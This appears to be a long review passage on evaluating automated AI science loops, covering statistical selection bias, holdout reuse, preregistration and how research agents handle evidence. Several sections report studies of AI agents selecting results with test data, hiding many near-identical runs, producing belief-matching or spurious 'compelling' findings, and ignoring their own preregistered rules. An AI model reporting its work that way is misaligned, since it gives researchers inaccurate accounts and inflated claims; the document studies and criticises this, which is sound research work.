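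Reviewers can test a specification as well as read it, by checking that it accepts a program they know is good and rejects one they know is bad. *Kernel Contracts* gives the example of a bad kernel that works for the sizes in the benchmark but fails for others it is supposed to handle. A specification that accepts this kernel is too weak. One that rejects it may still accept programs with other faults, so reviewers need to test it on a range of bad programs, including exploits from earlier searches.

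## Errors from picking the best of many noisy results

Even an evaluator without loopholes can lead a closed loop to select the wrong result if its scores are noisy. FunSearch could safely keep the largest of a million cap sets because a set's size is the same on every count. But a machine-learning method's measured accuracy depends partly on which questions are in the test. The top scorer among many methods is usually both good and lucky, so it tends to score lower on the next test.

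### Fifty methods that only guess

Suppose a loop tests 50 methods on 100 yes/no questions, and each method is truly right half the time. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true value, is

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The highest of 50 such scores lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the best method should score about 61%. On 100 new questions, it should fall back to 50%. The expected top score rises with the number of methods and falls with the number of questions:

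| Methods tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 51.6% |

Picking the top scorer still makes sense if the methods differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 50 should then score about 66% on 100 questions, but its true accuracy should be about 58%, so only half of its 16-point lead over the average method is real. Anthropic's automated researchers made roughly 150 attempts on each failure. If all the methods they tried were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

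### A thousand hypotheses

The same problem affects tests that return pass or fail instead of a score. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test detects a true effect 80% of the time (80% power) and has a 5% false-positive rate. The system should find 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and wrongly pass about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only 14% of the roughly 58 positives are true.

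Retesting each positive once on new data leaves about 6.4 true hypotheses and 2.5 false ones, so the true share rises to 72%. Retesting the nine or so survivors raises the share to 98% and keeps about five of the original ten true hypotheses. The two rounds add fewer than 70 tests to the first 1,000. But the repeats have to be independent. If a laboratory leaves out the same control both times, for example, the same false result can pass twice.

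The traditional alternative is to correct for multiple tests. A result counts as significant if its *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no effect, is at most 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. But the power of a typical test falls from 80% to about 10%, so the system should find only one of the ten true hypotheses. Restoring the power would take about three times as much data for every test. Retesting the positives takes much less data because only the promising hypotheses are tested again.

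### Agent designs that did worse than a vote

Gideoni and colleagues, whose simple baselines had done well on mathematical bounds, ran into this problem when they compared ways of designing AI agents automatically. Each design was a program that could call a language model up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The methods searched for designs that did well on the 30 questions from 2024, and the team tested the winning designs on questions from 2025.

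They compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another system for designing agents. Independent sampling tested 50 designs, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and ADAS up to 90. During the search, each design answered the 2024 questions three times.

All the winning designs lost more than 10 points between the two years. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a simple majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question, lost only about 5 points. On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat every design the search methods had found.

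The winners' scores also fell when the team retested them ten times on the 2024 questions, and a harder test can't explain that drop. Independent sampling had looked like the best search method, but after ten repetitions there was no clear difference between it and ShinkaEvolve.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take about 60 repetitions of each question. With only three repetitions, the same scaling gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good designs would gain about 5 points by chance, roughly the difference between the winners' losses and the majority vote's. Luck could therefore account for most of the extra loss.

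Testing every design 60 times would cost 20 times as much as usual, so the team recommends an evaluation cascade that gives a longer test only to, say, the top 20% of designs. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every design the longer test.

They also recommend comparing whole distributions of scores, because averages can hide how often one design beats another. Suppose one design always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of the time. To compare more than two designs, the team uses the *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a design beats one run of each of its rivals. This measure suits a user who needs reliable performance, but someone who can run a design many times and recognize a correct answer may still prefer the erratic design.

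With both changes, independent sampling found a design that beat all the earlier winners on the 2025 questions. That design performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, so the better evaluation removed the harm from selection but didn't make the search clearly worthwhile.

### How repeated looking uses up held-out data

A held-out test gives an unbiased score the first time someone uses it. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to test T methods at once:

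n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the T scores is off by more than that. With both set to 0.05, testing one method takes about 740 questions, testing 50 takes about 1,520, and testing 1,000 takes about 2,120. The number of questions grows slowly with the number of methods, but the formula assumes that nobody uses the test scores to design the next method, as a closed loop does.

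Repeatedly revising one program against the same test can inflate its score more than picking the best of many independent programs. In an extreme case, a program stores answers to 100 yes/no questions, starting with random guesses. The loop changes each answer in turn and keeps the change if the score rises. After trying 100 changes, the program answers all 100 questions correctly, but it would still score 50% on new ones. The best of 100 programs that guessed independently would have scored only about 63% on the original questions.

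One solution is to collect a new test set for every method, but 50 methods would need about 76,000 questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a solution that needs less data by limiting the information the loop gets from the held-out data. If a candidate scores about the same on the training data and the held-out data, the loop gets only the training score. Otherwise, it gets the held-out score with random noise added.

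This allows the held-out data to be reused more times, but not indefinitely. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. An automatic search may propose mostly bad hypotheses, so it still needs a final test whose results never go back into the loop.

### What research agents choose to report

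Some AI research systems select results using data they should have kept for the final test. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this with Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They gave each system five finished experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed only the order of the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

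Over 200 trials, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the best validation score 82% of the time before the test scores were reversed and 31.5% of the time afterward. The rate at which it chose the experiment with the worst validation score rose from 0% to 49%. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the best one fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. Both systems therefore used the test scores to select results, which makes the reported scores too high.

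Newer agents can make the same mistake. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran many nearly identical training runs on the InnovationEval benchmark and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents' records show that they knew they were doing this, but their reports mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Correcting for this selection left little of the claimed improvement.

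Selection can also happen with a single dataset, because researchers can analyze it in many reasonable ways. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short statement of belief, such as a view for or against immigration, and told them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. For each of four scientific questions, the team ran 20 agents with one belief and 20 with the opposing belief.

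The agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Shuffling the data to remove any real relationship shrank the gap but did not eliminate it. Reviewers still judged most of the individual reports sound. A model reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, 31 reports won approval from most of the human experts who reviewed them.

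This effect seems to depend on the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Miao and colleagues had used. But with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

The newer models did select results when the request encouraged it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment program that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

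If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one false positive in about 60% of trials (1 − 0.95^18). The higher rates suggest that agents also searched through subgroups or different versions of the analysis. The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, so the rates don't measure how agents behave when someone asks for a specific, planned test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. The researchers checked the code and the model's outputs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents drop claims this way.

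### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often correct for the number of tests they have run. In the simulated trials, three of the four models did so for nearly all their significant findings, typically counting more than 300 tests. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the main result. The corrected value appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model.

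Counting the tests an agent ran doesn't solve the problem either, because a valid correction must also include the tests it would have run if the data had looked different. An agent that sees a promising result may stop after ten tests when it would otherwise have tried a hundred others. When GPT-6.1-Sol analyzed data from a 1994 study of the minimum wage, it counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 other runs on versions of the data without a real effect, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

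Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice depends on the results. They reset the agent, rerun it on random parts of the data, and record how often it chooses the original analysis again. If it does so more often when that analysis gives a low p-value, they correct the original p-value upward:

corrected p = p · a₁ / (p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₀)

Here a₁ is how often the agent repeats its choice when the analysis gives a p-value no higher than the original, and a₀ is how often it does so otherwise. If the two rates are equal, p stays the same. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that employment had risen, with a p-value of 0.025. It repeated its choice in 12.6% of the samples with a p-value of 0.025 or lower and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Its upper confidence limit was 0.052, so the result was no longer clearly significant.

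In the simulated trials, this correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%. However, it requires many reruns (3,000 in the minimum-wage example) and makes real effects harder to detect. When the program had a real effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, while a single planned test would detect it 79% of the time. The method also can't account for a person who sees the results and rewrites the request.

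### Fixing the analysis in advance

A planned test needs no such correction, because nobody used the data to choose it. *Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists further choices researchers could adjust to get the result they want, including the model version, the computing budget, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs.

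A plan helps only if someone checks that the agent followed it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a rule for when its main result would count, then ignored it. The agent was testing whether embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of the data, improved predictions. Scrambled embeddings changed the results as much as real ones, yet the abstract presented the improvement as a finding. Another agent's abstract led with the largest of four estimates. A reviewer caught both problems, and the agents rewrote their papers.

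Preregistration is also easy to fake when the experiment takes only minutes. Someone can run many versions of an analysis with a language model, pick the best one and register it as the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that uses a model not yet released, so nobody can try it beforehand.

If there was no plan, reviewers need a record of everything the agent tried. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for selective reporting in a set of projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time but still wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. Such records are often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 67% disclosed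 the number of attempts and how they selected results, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records that would let others check.

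## When a loop's output counts as scientific knowledge

A closed loop can produce a result that people have good reason to believe, even though the language model inside it is often wrong. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

- *Soundness:* the evaluator accepts only candidates that have the specified property.
- *Independence:* the evaluator's verdict does not depend on the model that proposed the candidate.
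- *Conclusion:* people can trust an accepted candidate without trusting the model.

The argument draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between discovery, which is how scientists arrive at an idea, and justification, which is how they show that it is right. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that an idea can come from an accident or a dream. Scientists accept this because the evidence for the idea comes from somewhere else.

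*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won support partly because its developers had theoretical reasons to expect accurate predictions before any large-scale test. Its database now holds more than 200 million predictions, far more than experimenters can check, so anyone who uses an untested one relies on the model's track record. A closed loop's results are better supported because its evaluator tests every candidate.

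### Where the premises hold

A sound evaluator, meaning one that never accepts a false hypothesis, is enough wherever the hypotheses come from. Independence from the model that proposes them matters because most evaluators make mistakes. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. An evaluator that passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones accepts 90 true and 45 false hypotheses, so two-thirds of those it accepts are true. If the evaluator shares the model's errors and passes 60% of the false ones, it accepts 540 false hypotheses along with the 90 true ones, and only 14% of those it accepts are true.

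| Evaluator | Sound? | Independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Yes, if the code matches the problem | Yes, if people wrote or reviewed the code |
| Formal proof | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes, unless the model also wrote the statement |
| Simulator | Only for the simulated system | Usually |
| Physical measurement | No, because of noise, missing controls and misidentified products | The instrument is, but the model may choose the controls and interpret the data |
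| Model as judge | No | Often not, because the two models may have similar training |

The argument therefore works fully only for exact checkers and formal proofs. FunSearch's cap set, for example, has 512 vectors. Any two of them determine the one vector that would complete a line, so a skeptic can check all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the completing vector is never in the set. A computer can do this in a moment, and the skeptic doesn't need to know anything about FunSearch.

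However, we can learn little about how good FunSearch is from the cap set alone. We also need to know that only 4 of 140 runs found it. Even when a checker is enough to verify a result, a claim about the system that produced it always requires a record of the system's attempts.

### Matching the claim to the check

When an evaluator can be wrong, it is useful to ask how strong a claim the evidence supports. Li divides a claim into four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary on where it applies, and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Evidence *licenses* a claim if it provides the support that the field requires for such a claim. A licensed claim can still turn out to be false, and a claim that nobody has tested properly is unlicensed even if it is true.

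Li arranges claims on a ladder:

| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism | Plausibility and consistency with the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with baselines |
| L2 | Experiments in one system support it | Controls and statistics |
| L3 | Independent work supports it | Another laboratory, dataset or group of patients |
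| L4 | The mechanism holds up under intervention | Deliberate changes to the cause, with negative controls |
| L5 | The pattern holds generally, within stated limits | Replication under several conditions |
| L6 | People can use it in a drug, material or product | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in use |

Li places much of the current evidence from AI science systems at L1 to L3, though public descriptions can make it sound closer to L4 to L6. One example is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia. In expert-guided tests, some of the drugs acted against tumor cells in particular cell lines. These results support a claim about those drugs in those cell lines, but not the claim that Co-Scientist discovered a treatment. A paper's title can also imply too much even when its text is accurate, so Li applies the same standard to titles,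 abstracts and press releases.

The ladder doesn't fit every case. In mathematics, a checked proof is enough to establish a theorem, without replication. The yeast experiment with arginine and caffeine included an intervention and a negative control, which belong to L4, but no independent repeat, which belongs to L3. Li also lists separate dimensions of support, including the directness of the test, its independence from the system that proposed the hypothesis, and any contrary evidence. These are more informative than a single level, but each field still has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

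The same distinction helps explain why Zitnik and colleagues consider the evidence for the full loop in biomedicine still largely anecdotal, even though laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems. Each confirmation supports that particular finding, but to show that the whole loop works, researchers would also have to report how often its hypotheses failed and whether it revised them sensibly.

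### What a good evaluator doesn't provide

One objection is that the argument covers only questions that have an evaluator. People can build more evaluators, as Anthropic's team did for ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, but reducing an investigation to a single score can discard information. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that scientists change their objectives as they learn, while a system with one fixed objective is likely to discard anomalies. If a reaction produces little of the intended product but also an unexpected compound, a chemist may start to study that compound, while a loop that maximizes yield only records a bad result.

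A result can also score high without explaining anything. Davis mentions a FunSearch result on communication through a noisy channel, where the task was to find a large set of messages that the receiver could never confuse. For one version with seven symbols, FunSearch only matched the size of the largest known set, so its score was no improvement. But its set was simpler and easier for mathematicians to study. The score didn't measure that advantage, just as it didn't measure the value of the symmetry in FunSearch's code for admissible sets.

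Some explanations can be tested through their predictions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had an agent work out which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts for families of compounds, and why. In each of three tasks, the agent formed a general rule, then used it to predict the structures of compounds it had not examined when forming the rule. Success on new compounds is better evidence for an explanation than a good fit to old ones. However, a rule can predict well without identifying the cause, and these rules describe the computer model, which may differ from real materials.

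A result may also hold only under the conditions the loop tested. Ginkgo's protein recipe, for example, yielded about ten times as much in tubes as in small wells. The best response is to state the tested conditions as part of the claim and test outside them before claiming more. The claim is then less impressive, but the argument for reliability still holds.

The remaining objection is that choosing the question is part of science. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) argues that a system can run from idea to finished paper without producing scientific knowledge. It sets three further conditions: several objectives that don't reduce to one score, validators that differ from the producer, and a research community that can dispute and reuse the result. The argument for reliability can still support a loop's answer, since it concerns whether the answer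 is right. It doesn't show that the answer is worth having, so anyone who relies on it concedes that the loop did only part of the work. Zitnik and colleagues propose such a division of labor, with AI continuously reviewing hypotheses as results come in and scientists choosing which experiments to pursue.

### Seeking evidence against one's own hypothesis

When the evaluator is weak, the outcome depends on how well the agent interprets its results, especially evidence against its own hypothesis. People often handle such evidence badly. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. But the rule was "any three increasing numbers", so they could discover their mistake only by testing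 a triple that breaks their suspected rule, such as 5, 9, 20.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's participants got the rule right on their first announcement and 21 eventually did. Those who were right the first time had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

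Jhaveri and colleagues then gave a similar game, with a variety of rules, to 11 model configurations. Success ranged from 6% to 73%, and configurations that made more contradicting tests generally did better. Two prompts based on research with people raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six configurations that reason before answering. One prompt was to try opposites, and the other was to look for two complementary rules. The other five configurations gained little from the first prompt (19% to 25%) and did worse with the second (13%).

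A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the guess is broader than the true rule, so tests that contradict the guess aren't always the best choice. For example, if the guess is "even numbers rising by two" and the true rule is "even numbers rising by two, all below 10", then 8, 10, 12 fits the guess but fails the rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games designed so that early guesses tend to be too narrow. A model might see three vertebrates, for instance, when the hidden category is "animal". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of 100 games, and models that more often tested outside their current guess did better. This indicates that many models fail to adopt a useful strategy, but because the games were built to reward that strategy, the results can't show how much it matters in ordinary research.

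### Contrary evidence in research tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific areas. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and watching for colors and solids, with a limited amount of liquid. A language model labeled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked how the steps depended on one another. Its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on 25 runs.

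| Pattern | Share of runs that contained it |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and proceeded without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are worrying, but the 26% is a share of all runs, some of which may have produced no contrary evidence. It therefore doesn't show that agents ignored a refutation three times out of four. Evidence also went unused most often (82%) in routine tasks such as running simulations, where ignoring an output may do little harm. The figure was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses.

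Changing the software around the model made little difference. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. One or two steps from that record were enough to help in routine tasks, but in tasks such as identifying ions, agents improved only when they received nearly all of it.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind such results cannot justify them as knowledge. This applies when the agent itself decides what the evidence means. But people can still have good reason to believe a result if a sound evaluator supports it, whatever process produced it. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are no longer among the best models.

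Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the official answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They confirmed with a preselected statistic that each change had worked.

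The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data and 83% accurate with no data. When the evidence supported a different answer, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In only 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and followed it when it changed. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left".

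Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-established biology, which a scientist might reasonably cite as grounds for distrusting the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed the changed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyze the data, so their earlier answers probably depended heavily on prior knowledge of the genes.

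The benchmark's evaluator made the problem worse because it compared every answer with the original key, so an agent that followed the changed data usually scored lower than one that ignored it. Language-model judges given the key had the same fault. A loop that used such scores to train or select agents could make them less responsive to evidence.

### Making agents record their beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi's remedy is to make agents state and revise their beliefs explicitly. Their system gives each hypothesis a probability, which the agent can change only when it attaches evidence. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported once its probability reaches 0.8 and as refuted once it falls to 0.2. In one case, the agent gave an explanation based on electron arrangements a probability of 0.50, then lowered the probability to 0.14 after testing and rejected the explanation.

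An ordinary planning agent using the same model, GPT-5.5, never explicitly updated a belief in three runs, partly because only the new system's tools prompted the model for a probability. The comparison also doesn't show that the new system reached better conclusions. None of its hypotheses that started with a probability above 0.7 fell below 0.5. The new system may have been good at recognizing strong hypotheses, or it may have tested the ones it favored too leniently.

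The agent also decides for itself how far to move each probability and whether its evidence is trustworthy. Probability theory offers a stricter standard, known as Bayes' rule:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If an experiment then produces a result that is eight times as likely when the hypothesis is false, the odds should fall to 1 to 2 and the probability to 0.33. An agent that lowers the probability only to 0.7 has ignored most of the evidence. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current AI scientist systems typically score hypotheses by rules of thumb instead of updating probabilities this way. In *EvoSCM* (2026), agents maintain an explicit causal model, which they can revise when its predictions fail.

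It is unclear whether agents handle contrary evidence worse than human scientists do, because neither Ríos-García and colleagues nor Zhang and Li gave people the same tasks. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how agents, like human learners, commit early to a hypothesis and interpret new evidence as support for it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* adds that people need training before they routinely ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. Unlike an agent working alone, human scientists also have colleagues who can challenge them and reputations to protect.

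### What a reader needs to see

A reader who sees only a successful result can't tell what else the system tried. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, describe the missing evidence as the analyses that would have refuted a claim but nobody ran or published. They propose that researchers use agents mainly to look for ways a claim could fail, rather than to build the most persuasive case for it.

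| What to report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them | How much of the result could be luck |
| Failures and inconclusive runs | How often the system works, and on what |
| Human hints and interventions | How much the system contributed |
| A record linking each result to its hypothesis | Whether the hypothesis came before the result |
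| An independent repeat | Whether the result depends on one laboratory, batch or dataset |

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sets out a more detailed standard for physical experiments. Before collecting data, researchers should record the question, the rival answers, the criterion for success and the available resources. For each attempt, they should keep the raw signals, the conditions the software requested and the conditions the equipment produced. A reader can then see, for example, that a robot added 3 microliters instead of 5, so the experiment tested a different mixture from the one planned. For each claim, researchers should list the candidates it was chosen from and the rule for confirming it.

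Researchers meet some of these standards more often than others. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that they stated where people entered the process for 88% of the systems it surveyed and released code for 83%, but less often disclosed their attempts and how they selected results. Readers need the actual prompts and hints, not just a statement that people took part, because a single sentence can change the outcome, as in AlphaEvolve's Nikodym experiment.

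The record also has to be hard to rewrite. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's system, new entries never replace old ones, and each contains a code computed from the entry before it. If someone changed an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. This protects the history but doesn't ensure that the evidence is good, and Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

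An independent repeat is the most valuable evidence for a laboratory result, and automation could make repeats more common. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that researchers used the robot Eve to test claims from the cancer literature on breast-cancer cell lines, with two teams doing the experiments. Such work is rare partly because researchers get more credit for a new discovery than for checking an old one.

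A failed replication by an AI system needs checking too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that tries to reproduce published papers. It reproduced claims from some papers but failed on several whose results its developers believe are sound. Until such agents are more reliable, a person has to check the record of a failed attempt to see whether the original claim or the replication was at fault.
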